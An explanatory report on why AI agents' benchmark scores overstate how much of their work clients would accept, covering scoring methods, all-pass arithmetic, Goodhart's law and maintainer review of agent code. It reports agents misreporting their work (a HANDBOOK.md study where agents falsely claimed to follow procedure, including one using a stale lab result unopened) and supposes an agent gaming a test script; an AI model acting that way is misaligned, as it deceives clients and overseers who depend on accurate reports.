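# Benchmark success and client acceptance of AI agents' work

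## How agents' work is scored and how clients decide

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a desktop, over many steps to finish a task. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way, and scores on many of these have climbed quickly. A client who pays for work writes a brief (a description of the work wanted), receives a deliverable (the finished files) and either accepts or rejects it as the commissioned work. Agents often do far worse on client acceptance than their benchmark scores suggest.

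In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported how well AI models did its own office work. Six models each got one attempt at 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research report, with about the context a new hire would have and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to assess an employee. If a person had submitted that work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes on all 11 tasks. This result partly reflects how the tasks were chosen, because Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task once one model could do it acceptably most of the time. Epoch also judged the work by its own standards for staff, with no outside client. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)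 found that newer models also missed the employee standard.

An invented example shows how such numbers can differ. A bakery wants an animated advertisement. It sends an agent a recorded voice-over and a short brief asking for about 60 seconds of flat 2D animation that follows the voice-over and ends with the shop's name and address. The agent returns a video that looks fine for half a minute. Then the pictures start to lag, and by the end they are four seconds behind, so the narrator describes wedding cakes while the screen still shows bread rolls.

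An AI agent's video for a bakery can score well on three kinds of test even though the bakery can't use it. The video passes a test script, which checks that the file opens, lasts between 55 and 65 seconds and has a sound track. A grader with a ten-item checklist gives it 90%, failing it only on timing. Another grader compares it with a rival agent's attempt, without knowing which system made which. The bakery's video wins easily because the rival's breaks off after eight seconds, though it would lose to a professional animator's version.

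The job is fairly ordinary. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar real job, which was to make an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care firm. The only input file was the voice-over.

### Automated tests

An automated test is a program that runs or inspects the deliverable and returns a pass or a fail. Such tests suit code best. The standard example is *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a real issue (a bug report or request filed with the project), which the agent must resolve by changing the code. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, the benchmark's makers took tests that came with the original developers' fix and confirmed that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. An agent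 succeeds if its patch (the change to the code) applies and the tests then pass.

Running tests on a patch checks its behaviour only in the cases somebody thought to test. Most of the work is in the setup. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that someone has to build a working environment for each code repository, and that every candidate patch needs its own test run. After that, no person has to review the patch, which is convenient but means that a patch can pass even if it is clumsy or breaks something that no test covers. The tests may also be faulty. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) notes that some SWE-bench tasks had vague issue descriptions or misleading tests, and that OpenAI responded with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks vetted by professional developers.

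Tests can check less when the work isn't code. A script can measure the length of the bakery's video but not whether anyone would want to watch it. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work whose outputs range from reports to video, gives much the same reason for going beyond fixed checks: they can't establish whether a report adequately addresses its audience.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or an AI model uses to grade the deliverable. For *DuMateBench*, an AI model drafts each rubric from the task instructions and reference material before any grading starts, and people then review it. Each rubric has three to sixteen criteria, and each criterion has a weight and gets a score from 0 to 4.

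Benchmarks differ in how they combine many marks into one result. Some add the marks up to give partial credit, so the score rises with each check passed, even if nobody could use the work as a whole. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, counts a task as passed only if every criterion is met. With the same marks, the bakery's video gets 90% under the first rule and zero under the second.

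*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) gives a response an "ACCEPT" verdict when its average rubric mark reaches 2.5 and a separate verifier score reaches 0.80. The researchers chose these cut-offs, so the verdict does not record a client's decision, and different cut-offs would give a different acceptance rate.

The cost of a rubric comes upfront, from writing and checking it. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* reports that scoring one more patch costs a fraction of a cent when an AI model is the grader. The paper lists as "not established" that its scores measure how well a patch meets the requirements, beyond their agreement with tests.

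A rubric also misses whatever its writer left out. *FinProBench* (2026), which covers financial work, requires at least one criterion for every explicit requirement in the task prompt. This rule cannot cover unstated requirements, although *FinProBench* derives its rubrics from professionals' deliverables, which may bring some of them in. Work can also meet every criterion and still look amateurish. For this reason, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) abandoned the detailed rubrics they had tried for freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*. The problem was clearest in design work.

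### Pairwise comparison and Elo ratings

In a pairwise comparison, a grader looks at two deliverables for the same brief and picks the better one or calls a tie. The comparison is blind if the grader doesn't know who or what made each. The grader needs no checklist, so polish, style and anything else the grader notices can affect the choice.

How much a win means depends on what the agent's work is compared with. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how experts in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, compare the AI's output with a human professional's. A win or tie against a professional has some bearing on whether the work would be acceptable in an office, but a win over another agent may have none, because both outputs could be unusable, as when an expert picks the better of two bad advertisements.

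Researchers often boil comparisons between agents down to Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each agent gets a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of agents A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 100-point rating lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead about 76%. Mazeika and colleagues calculate the ratings with a Bradley–Terry fit, choosing the set of ratings that best accounts for all the recorded preferences at once.

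Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every agent's rating would change no prediction. A client therefore cannot tell from a rating of 1,500 alone how much of an agent's work would be usable. Mazeika and colleagues provide a reference point by fixing the human professionals' rating at 1,000. GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes no human work in its comparisons. Brand and Burnham point out that it therefore cannot measure the share of tasks on which an agent equals or beats a professional.

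Having people judge agents' work takes time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 17.4 minutes comparing two agents' deliverables.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole

The remaining method is holistic judgment, in which an evaluator goes through all the files and gives one verdict on whether the work is acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues use this method in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it is at least as good as what the professional delivered. They read the brief, look at the professional's version and open the agent's files. They fail the work as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable, but they allow small blemishes similar to those in the professional's version.

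Having people accept or reject the work comes closest to what a client does, but it takes evaluators a lot of time. Each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, so evaluating one agent on all 230 test projects, with three evaluators per project, takes roughly 130 hours. A rejection also doesn't show how badly the work failed, so the bakery's video and an empty file count the same. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report Elo ratings, which can show progress among agents that nearly always fail.

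Grading of this kind is fairly new. SWE-bench made tests the usual way to grade coding agents from 2023. In 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index introduced comparison with professionals' work, and the Remote Labor Index also included an explicit question about acceptance. By 2026, some coding benchmarks were moving in the same direction. Senior SWE-Bench, for example, reports a basic solve rate and a stricter "tasteful" rate that also takes into account design preferences and a judge's score for taste (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*).

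### The set-up behind a score

Under any scoring method, graders see only the agent's output, which depends on the scaffold and elicitation as well as the model. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a working loop. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, scaffold and budget to bring out what a model can do. With too little elicitation, a model looks less capable than it is.

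Brand and Burnham suspected this of the first Remote Labor Index runs, which gave agents an hour per project and little of the relevant software. One of the scaffolds was a Linux desktop, where Photoshop doesn't run. In later runs, the Center for AI Safety, which developed the benchmark with Scale AI, allowed up to 24 hours and installed more than 30 professional applications. It also added a critic, a second agent that opens each deliverable and checks it against the brief as a demanding client might. The working agent revises the deliverable until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. An acceptance figure therefore depends on the model, scaffold and budget, and two figures for the same model may not be comparable.

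### What a client does differently

An agent's work can score well on a checklist and still be useless to the client. A bakery owner who orders an advertisement, for example, can't use nine tenths of one, and the quality of the drawing hardly matters if the timing is off. Conversely, a client may not care about a fault that would lose the work a point on the checklist.

Suppose also that the owner plans to show the video on a screen in the shop window, where passers-by can't hear it. The video needs captions, but the brief doesn't mention them. A human animator might have asked where the video would run. Agents in the Remote Labor Index couldn't have, because Mazeika and colleagues instructed them in the prompt not to ask questions. The benchmark also leaves out kinds of work that inherently require dealing with a client.

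A client also wouldn't usually stop at the first version. The owner would probably write back and ask for the timing to be fixed. Brand and Burnham observe that the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents (a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks) all go from a single prompt to a single set of outputs, whereas people at work go back and forth over goals and feedback. Agents on these benchmarks therefore can't clear up a vague brief or repair a small fault after feedback, but they also don't face clients who change the request halfway through.

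Clients also have more at stake than evaluators. The owner pays for the video, puts the shop's name on it and loses customers if the address is wrong, while an evaluator who makes a poor call goes on to the next project. But having more at stake doesn't always make a client stricter. If the opening is two days away and the price is low enough, the owner might accept a video that a careful evaluator would fail.

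### Judged and actual acceptance

Acceptance is "judged" when an evaluator imagines how the client would decide, and "actual" when a real recipient decides. Nearly all published figures are for judged acceptance, largely for practical reasons. A fair comparison requires every agent to do the same job, but a real client needs the job done only once and has little reason to review repeated failed attempts.

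Benchmark makers use finished jobs or make up new ones. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of their projects from freelancers as old work samples, at an average of $41 each. The freelancers also supplied the briefs, so the original clients took no part in the grading. GDPval's tasks never had clients, because experts devised them. Freelance platforms and companies' code repositories do contain records of actual decisions, but price, deadlines and rounds of revision all affect those decisions, and the businesses that hold the records don't have to publish them.

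It is hard to say whether evaluators who imagine themselves as clients are stricter or more lenient than real clients. They can compare the work with a professional's version, which a real client could not do, and this probably leads them to reject more of it. The Remote Labor Index's limit of 20 minutes per judgment probably leads them to reject less, since some faults appear only when somebody tries to use the work. Brand and Burnham add that they know little about how GDPval and the Remote Labor Index get experts to think like a customer with money at stake rather than judge by appearance. Mazeika and colleagues do describe training videos and written guidance on the "reasonable client", and they audited evaluators until they mostly agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the evaluators had the same client in mind, but much weaker evidence that the people who originally paid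 for the work would have made the same decisions.

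## Why a high score can go with few acceptable deliverables

Suppose an agent produces 100 deliverables, a grader marks each one against a rubric of 20 checks, and the agent passes 95% of the checks overall. Anywhere from 0 to 95 of the deliverables could pass all 20 checks.

### Partial credit and the all-pass rate

In this invented example, a grader gives 2,000 marks across 100 deliverables, and 100 of the marks are failures, so the average score is 95%. Those failures could all fall on five deliverables, leaving the other 95 flawless, or there could be one on each deliverable, leaving none flawless.

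Between these extremes lies the case where failures are independent, so that the result of one check gives no clue to the others. The chances then multiply. For n checks, each with a pass rate of p,

all-pass rate = p^n = 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Only 36 of the 100 deliverables would then be flawless. Longer rubrics lower that share. Rubrics in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, average 150 checks. An agent that passed each of 150 independent checks 99% of the time would pass all of them on only 22% of tasks. But a client may accept work that fails some checks. The bankers who wrote these rubrics gave "critical" checks ten times the weight of "nice to have" ones. If only five of the 20 checks in the invented example were blockers (checks whose failure alone causes rejection), the client would accept 0.95^5, or 77%, of the work.

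When failures aren't independent, the average score S gives only limits:

1 − n(1 − S) ≤ all-pass rate ≤ pass rate on the hardest check

If each deliverable faces 20 checks, an average score of 95% or lower doesn't guarantee that any deliverable is flawless, because every one could fail at least one check. At 99%, there is only one failed check for every five deliverables on average, so at least 80% of them must be flawless.

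When one check is much harder than the rest, it limits how many attempts can pass them all. In one *ShellBench* task, agents had to choose a restaurant from conflicting records and name the files that settled the budget and timing. They chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed all nine checks in only 220, or 26%. Another 518 attempts failed only on naming the files. Without that requirement, 87% would have passed. The request asked for the files, so these were real failures, though a user who only needed a restaurant might not mind.

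Most failed work is partly right. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research benchmarks, attempts that failed overall passed 52% to 66% of their individual tests on average. Every agent's partial-credit score was 21.7 to 35.9 points higher than its all-or-nothing score.

Failures also tend to cluster, partly because several parts of a job can depend on one decision. *Interlock* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how outputs can agree with one another and still share an unsupported assumption. If the assumption is wrong, they all fail. Clustering is easy to see in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, where former consultants marked 70 responses from each agent on five criteria. A zero on any criterion meant automatic rejection. The last column below is calculated from the number of zeros on each criterion.

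| Agent | Zeros (of 350 marks) | Responses with a zero (of 70) | Responses expected if zeros were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 35 | 7 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 29 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 21 | 49 |

Gemini got more zeros than Claude, but in fewer responses, so the rule rejected less of its work. All of o3's zeros were in seven responses, each of which failed all five criteria.

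A client will usually prefer an agent's failures to be concentrated in a few jobs. If an agent ruins five jobs out of 100 and does the other 95 perfectly, the client has five jobs to redo, and ruined work is easy to spot, whereas one mistake in every job leaves the client with 100 mistakes to find and fix.

Two agents with nearly the same all-pass rate can differ in how their failed checks are spread across attempts. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks governed by a long company handbook, with about 13 automated checks per task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed every check in 21.9% of attempts and GPT-5.5 in 21.5%. When the researchers allowed one failed check per attempt, Opus rose to roughly 46% and GPT-5.5 only to about 32%. If the checks were independent and equally hard, both would have reached about 57%, so both agents' failures tend to occur together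 in the same attempts, and GPT-5.5's do so more. This comparison is rough because the tasks had from 3 to 27 checks. Allowing one failure is also generous, because the missed check was often a control, such as a required approval.

### Requirements outside the grading

If the client requires everything that the grader checks, and perhaps more, then

P(accept) = P(passes what is graded) × P(passes the rest, given that it passes what is graded)

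Suppose 80% of an agent's videos pass the bakery's test script, and 30% of those also have good timing, decent drawing and whatever else the owner needs. The owner then accepts 24% of the videos (0.8 × 0.3). If the agent learns to pass the script every time but the ungraded part of its work doesn't improve, acceptance rises only to 30%.

The second factor has to be measured on the work that passed, because an agent may do well in every respect on easy jobs and badly on hard ones. *ANCHOR* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives some reason to doubt that work which passes the tests is also much better in other ways. It records whether the agent completed the task and, separately, whether it met every item on a checklist of constraints. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of tasks and met the full checklist on 19.0%. Even if it completed every task on which it met the full checklist, at least 24.6% of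 all tasks ended with finished work that broke a constraint.

The true figure is probably higher. Across 18 pairings of model and scaffold, agents met the full checklist only 1.74 percentage points more often when they completed the task than when they failed it. If the same difference held for Opus 4.8, about 20% of its completed tasks would also be fully compliant. Since it completed 43.6% of tasks, about 9% of all tasks would be both completed and fully compliant.

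The second factor can also be close to one. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, the share of attempts that met every criterion was within about 2.3 percentage points of the share that an automated judge passed overall. The tasks were short, with about eight criteria each. A client is likely to have more unstated wishes than that for an advertisement.

The formula fails when the client doesn't care about something on the rubric, because acceptance could then be higher than the all-pass rate.

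### A fixed bar and steady progress

Many qualities of a deliverable, such as how well an animation flows, come in degrees. A simple model treats the quality of an agent's work as a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how much the quality varies from job to job). The client accepts whatever lies above a fixed bar b:

P(accept) = Φ((μ − b)/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table shows the effect of improving the agent's average by one standard deviation at a time.

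| Average quality relative to the bar | Share accepted | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 0.1% | |
| 2 below | 2% | 2 points |
| 1 below | 16% | 14 points |
| At the bar | 50% | 34 points |
| 1 above | 84% | 34 points |

If each step took a year, someone who looked only at acceptance would see almost no change in the first year and a large jump in the third, although the agent had improved by the same amount each year. Comparisons between successive versions would have shown steady progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that, in general, any smoothly changing score can appear to change abruptly when a benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a threshold.

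Acceptance depends on how much the quality of an agent's work varies, as well as on its average. If an agent's mean is one standard deviation below the bar, doubling the spread raises acceptance from 16% to 31%, because more of its best work clears the bar. Agents can therefore rank differently by average score than by acceptance rate. *EverydayBench* (2026) counts a task as passed if the overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. One agent, the Qwen Code scaffold running GPT-6 Sol, ranked 17th by average score but eighth by pass rate. A wide spread in its scores could produce this difference. Across all agents, the two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90.

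The quality of real work doesn't always follow a bell curve. Gemini's consulting work, for example, had the highest share of responses that passed every automated check but also many that failed completely, which suggests a distribution with two peaks. Clients also differ in how good work must be for them to accept it. If their thresholds vary as much as the quality of the agent's work, an agent whose average quality is two standard deviations below the average threshold gets about 8% of its work accepted instead of 2%, and acceptance then rises more gradually as the agent improves.

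The all-pass formula is also central to a dispute about AI progress in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a correct answer needs L correct tokens and each is right with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is about p^L. A smooth rise in p then looks like a sudden new ability. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true.

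"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models come from how answers are scored. On arithmetic by models in the GPT-3 family, the jumps became smooth curves when answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of all or nothing. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under only two metrics, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

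Several replies point to jumps that remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two sets of exam questions. Performance improved only after the models' text-prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability a model gave to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random seeds. Their results still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticizes the statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used on BIG-Bench. Four models of increasing size scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing emergence under that test, despite the obvious jump.

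These replies make it unlikely that metrics explain every jump, but they don't refute the threshold effect. For deliverables, the threshold is more than an artifact of scoring, because a client has to accept or reject the work. A sudden rise in acceptance would therefore matter commercially even if the agent's ability had grown smoothly.

### Rounds of revision

Feedback can raise acceptance well above the one-attempt rate. Let a_1 be the chance that the client accepts the first version, and a_2, a_3 and so on the chance of acceptance in each later round if the client has rejected everything so far. Then

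P(accepted within k rounds) = 1 − (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)…(1 − a_k)

If a client accepts 20% of first versions and, after giving specific feedback, 40% of the revised versions in each of two further rounds, the client eventually accepts 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 71%, of the deliverables. An agent that scores 20% on a one-attempt benchmark could therefore satisfy most clients who are willing to give feedback twice.

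Without feedback, three independent attempts with a 20% chance each would produce at least one success on 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, of jobs. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that every job is equally hard. If the agent has a 40% chance on half the jobs and none on the other half, its first attempts still succeed 20% of the time, but three attempts succeed on only 39% of jobs. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for small language models on 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell quickly as attempts were added, but success rates varied so much between problems that the average across problems fell far more slowly. Feedback helps most if it makes impossible jobs feasible, for example by telling the agent that the video needs captions.

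Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can recognise the good one. *ShellBench* reports the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts passes and the share on which all three pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of passing on each attempt would score 94% on the first measure and 22% on the second. A client who runs that agent once and trusts the result still has a 60% chance of getting usable work.

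### When it pays to try the agent first

A rejected deliverable may still save time if repairing it is quicker than starting again. Let H be the time a person needs to do the whole job, M the agent's running time, R the time to review its work, F the time to repair work that isn't acceptable, and a the chance that it is. Trying the agent first takes, on average,

M + R + (1 − a)F

This pays when the total is less than H, which means when

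a > 1 − (H − M − R)/F

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates most of these quantities for its tasks. The average task took an expert 404 minutes, and reviewing an AI deliverable took 109. The paper assumes that the expert redoes the whole task if the AI's work isn't good enough, so F equals H. If we ignore the few minutes the model needs, the break-even point is 109/404, or 27%.

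Some of the models tested would have slowed experts down, and others would have sped them up. GPT-4o's deliverables beat the professional's 12.5% of the time, and an expert who tried it first would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. GPT-5's won 39.0% of the time, which would have raised the speed to 1.12 times normal. If the expert instead kept asking for new versions until one was good enough, the speed would have been 1.39 times normal with GPT-5 and 0.46 times normal with GPT-4o. Patwardhan and colleagues note that these repeated-attempt estimates probably understate the benefit, because experts would adjust their prompts after each failure and get faster at reviewing. A deliverable can also be acceptable without beating the professional's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar".

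The result depends heavily on repair time. If fixing a rejected deliverable takes half as long as doing the job from scratch, review and repair together take 311 minutes, compared with 404 for the job itself. Trying the agent would then save time even if none of its work were acceptable as delivered. If the work is so muddled that repair takes the expert 20% longer than a fresh start, the break-even acceptance rate rises to about 39%.

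Reviewing the output is also only part of the human effort. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which values AI work on GDPval tasks, uses records of the time experts spent working with AI, including setup, prompting, monitoring, correction and waiting. Another 40 minutes of such effort per task would raise the GDPval break-even point from 27% to 37%.

Defects that get past the reviewer change the sum again. Let d be the extra chance of a missed defect compared with a professional's work, and D its cost in working time. Trying the agent first then pays when

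M + R + (1 − a)F + dD < H

According to the GDPval figures, trying GPT-5 once saves about 44 minutes per task. If an extra 2% of tasks had a missed defect, and each defect led to an average of 37 hours of lost time, the saving would disappear. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3% of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to a human expert's work as catastrophic, though a reviewer would presumably catch some of them.

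Agents can make defects harder to catch by misreporting their work. Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed attempt, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a laboratory result that was a day too old, without opening the result. It then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. A client who reviews only the agent's summary saves time on R but is more likely to miss an expensive mistake.

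### Products with one weak part

Economists had a version of the all-pass formula long before AI agents. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model of production after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires n tasks, and q_i is the share of its full value that the product can be expected to keep after task i. With capital left out,

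expected value = full value × q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

With 20 tasks at q = 0.95, the expected value is 36% of the maximum. A q of 0.95 can mean that a worker ruins the product 5% of the time or that the worker always takes 5% off its value. The two are equivalent for Kremer's firms, which care only about the average, but not for a client who must accept or reject each deliverable. If each worker ruins the product 5% of the time, 36% of deliverables are perfect, but if each always takes 5% off, every deliverable is worth only 36% of the maximum and the client might reject them all.

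The model suits work whose parts depend on one another, such as an advertisement or a financial model. It fits less well where a client can use the good parts and discard the rest. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones contrasts O-ring jobs with "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. If an agent tags 1,000 photographs and gets 950 right, most of the work is probably useful, and partial credit is a fair measure. Some flawed goods also sell at a discount, such as the slightly imperfect garments that Kremer says go for half price.

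Kremer also assumes that firms can't replace quality with quantity, since two mediocre copywriters can't do the work of a good one. Cheap agents weaken this assumption, because a client can order ten versions and keep the best if someone has time to review them. Checking the work between stages also helps. Suppose a job has four stages and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. Without checks, 41% of jobs come out right. If a person catches every error and the agent gets one more try at each stage, that rises to 85%.

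When the qualities of tasks multiply, this also affects which work firms give to AI. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that in such a model, automating some tasks can raise the value of the tasks that people still do. Counting the tasks AI can perform would then overstate how many workers it displaces. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) finds that a firm may do best to give AI a run of adjacent steps, including some that people do better. Both results are theoretical, although the second paper also finds evidence that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones.

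### Optimising for the score

The link between rubric scores and client acceptance may weaken once developers train or select agents for high scores. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

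*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional mechanism operates whenever a measure is imperfect, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a benchmark score is true quality plus random error, and that quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. An agent that scores four points above average will then, on average, be only two points above average in true quality. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, but the client should expect its work to be less far above average than its score.

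Extremal Goodhart, which can be much worse, occurs when optimisation produces work unlike the work on which the measure was reliable. When people are trying to make an advertisement, passing the bakery's test script might be a reasonable sign of competence. An agent trained only to pass the script could return a silent, one-minute video of a photograph of a bun, which would pass but which the bakery would not accept as an advertisement.

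In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the real goal. Further optimisation is useless for the goal under the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful under the strong form. Large gaps make these outcomes more likely because the very highest scores then tend to come from exploiting the measure. A test script with an easy loophole is more dangerous in this respect than a rubric with many small errors.

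Training on a strict rubric can also work well. Hao and colleagues trained two models on their own attempts, using only those that passed every required check by an automated judge. On AutomationBench, a separate benchmark of business workflows, one model's task pass rate rose from 14.3% to 18.3% and the other's from 9.0% to 13.5%. Both also improved on two other outside benchmarks. Other researchers had written those tasks, so the models had learned more than how to pass one judge's checks. But all three benchmarks use fixed criteria, so the models could still have failed to improve on things that only a client would notice.

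## Code that passes tests but would not be merged

Software allows the cleanest comparison between test results and acceptance because researchers can grade the same piece of work both ways. In an open-source project, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it (add it to the official code), ask for changes or reject it. If an agent's pull request passes the tests but a maintainer wouldn't merge it, the two results can't differ because of a different model, task or scaffold. Maintainers don't pay for the work, but they have to maintain the code afterwards, so they have much the same reason as a client to be careful.

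### Fifteen submissions, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a small comparison of this kind. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR chose only issues for which those developers had also written tests, which the agent couldn't see. It threw out runs in which the agent had found the original fix on GitHub.

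The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then picked one run per issue at random, skipped three for lack of time, and judged that the projects could not merge any of the other 15 without substantial extra work. The table gives the share of submissions with each kind of fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
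| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of the five faults. Those that passed the tests were much more likely to have the core function right, but they did about as badly as the others on everything else. Only four submissions passed, so this is weak evidence. Even if half of the agent's test-passing work were mergeable, a reviewer who looked at four such submissions would find none mergeable about 6% of the time. The study therefore shows that a gap between passing tests and being mergeable can exist, but provides little information about its size.

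METR's staff also estimated how long a person would need to fix each submission. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 submissions and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests. The latter is about a third of the 78 minutes the original developers took for an average issue. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. If they are right, trying the agent first would still save time if running it and reviewing its work took less than 36 minutes, the difference between the 78-minute average issue and the 42-minute average repair.

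One of the test-passing submissions was a function for extracting part of a text without splitting any visible character. This is harder than it sounds because some visible characters, such as a family emoji, consist of several characters joined together. The issue gave the function's name and its three inputs, and linked to a related part of the library. The original developer's 26 tests covered ten kinds of input. In one test, the text was a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, and the function had to return only the pizza. Others used Hindi or Chinese text, or counted positions backwards from the end.

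The agent's function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the developer's. But it was longer, did not use the library's existing function for counting characters, and included input checks that METR considered redundant. The agent also did not write adequate tests or documentation, and it broke the formatting rules. METR put the repair time at 15 minutes.

Another submission applied a given operation to every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list, while the developer's returned nothing. Neither the issue nor the tests specified which was right, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure, though in a normal review someone would have asked which was intended.

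Better instructions might have prevented some of these faults. METR instructed the agent to run the project's formatting checks and include any code used for testing, but the prompt had no instructions about documentation. METR also used a basic scaffold. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict standards, and a company might accept an undocumented function in an internal tool that these projects would not.

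### Blind review by maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, by Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush. ("PR" means pull request, and "main" is the official version of the code.) This time the judges were four real maintainers, whom METR recruited by email: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, the vetted set of 500 tasks. The patches came from existing runs by Epoch AI and covered 95 issues and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second half of 2025.

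The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects from the time when the issue was open. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Their decisions were hypothetical, since no patch went into a live project.

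METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each patch. There is some evidence that reviewers judge code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a revision that had passed the automated checks. They were less willing when an AI had written it, for all eight types of change. The difference was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. For that type, 146 respondents rated the AI's revision lower than the human's, and 21 rated it higher. METR concedes that the maintainers may still have recognised agents' patches by their style.

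Nearly all the patches under review had passed the tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as ones that maintainers would also reject.

### The human baseline

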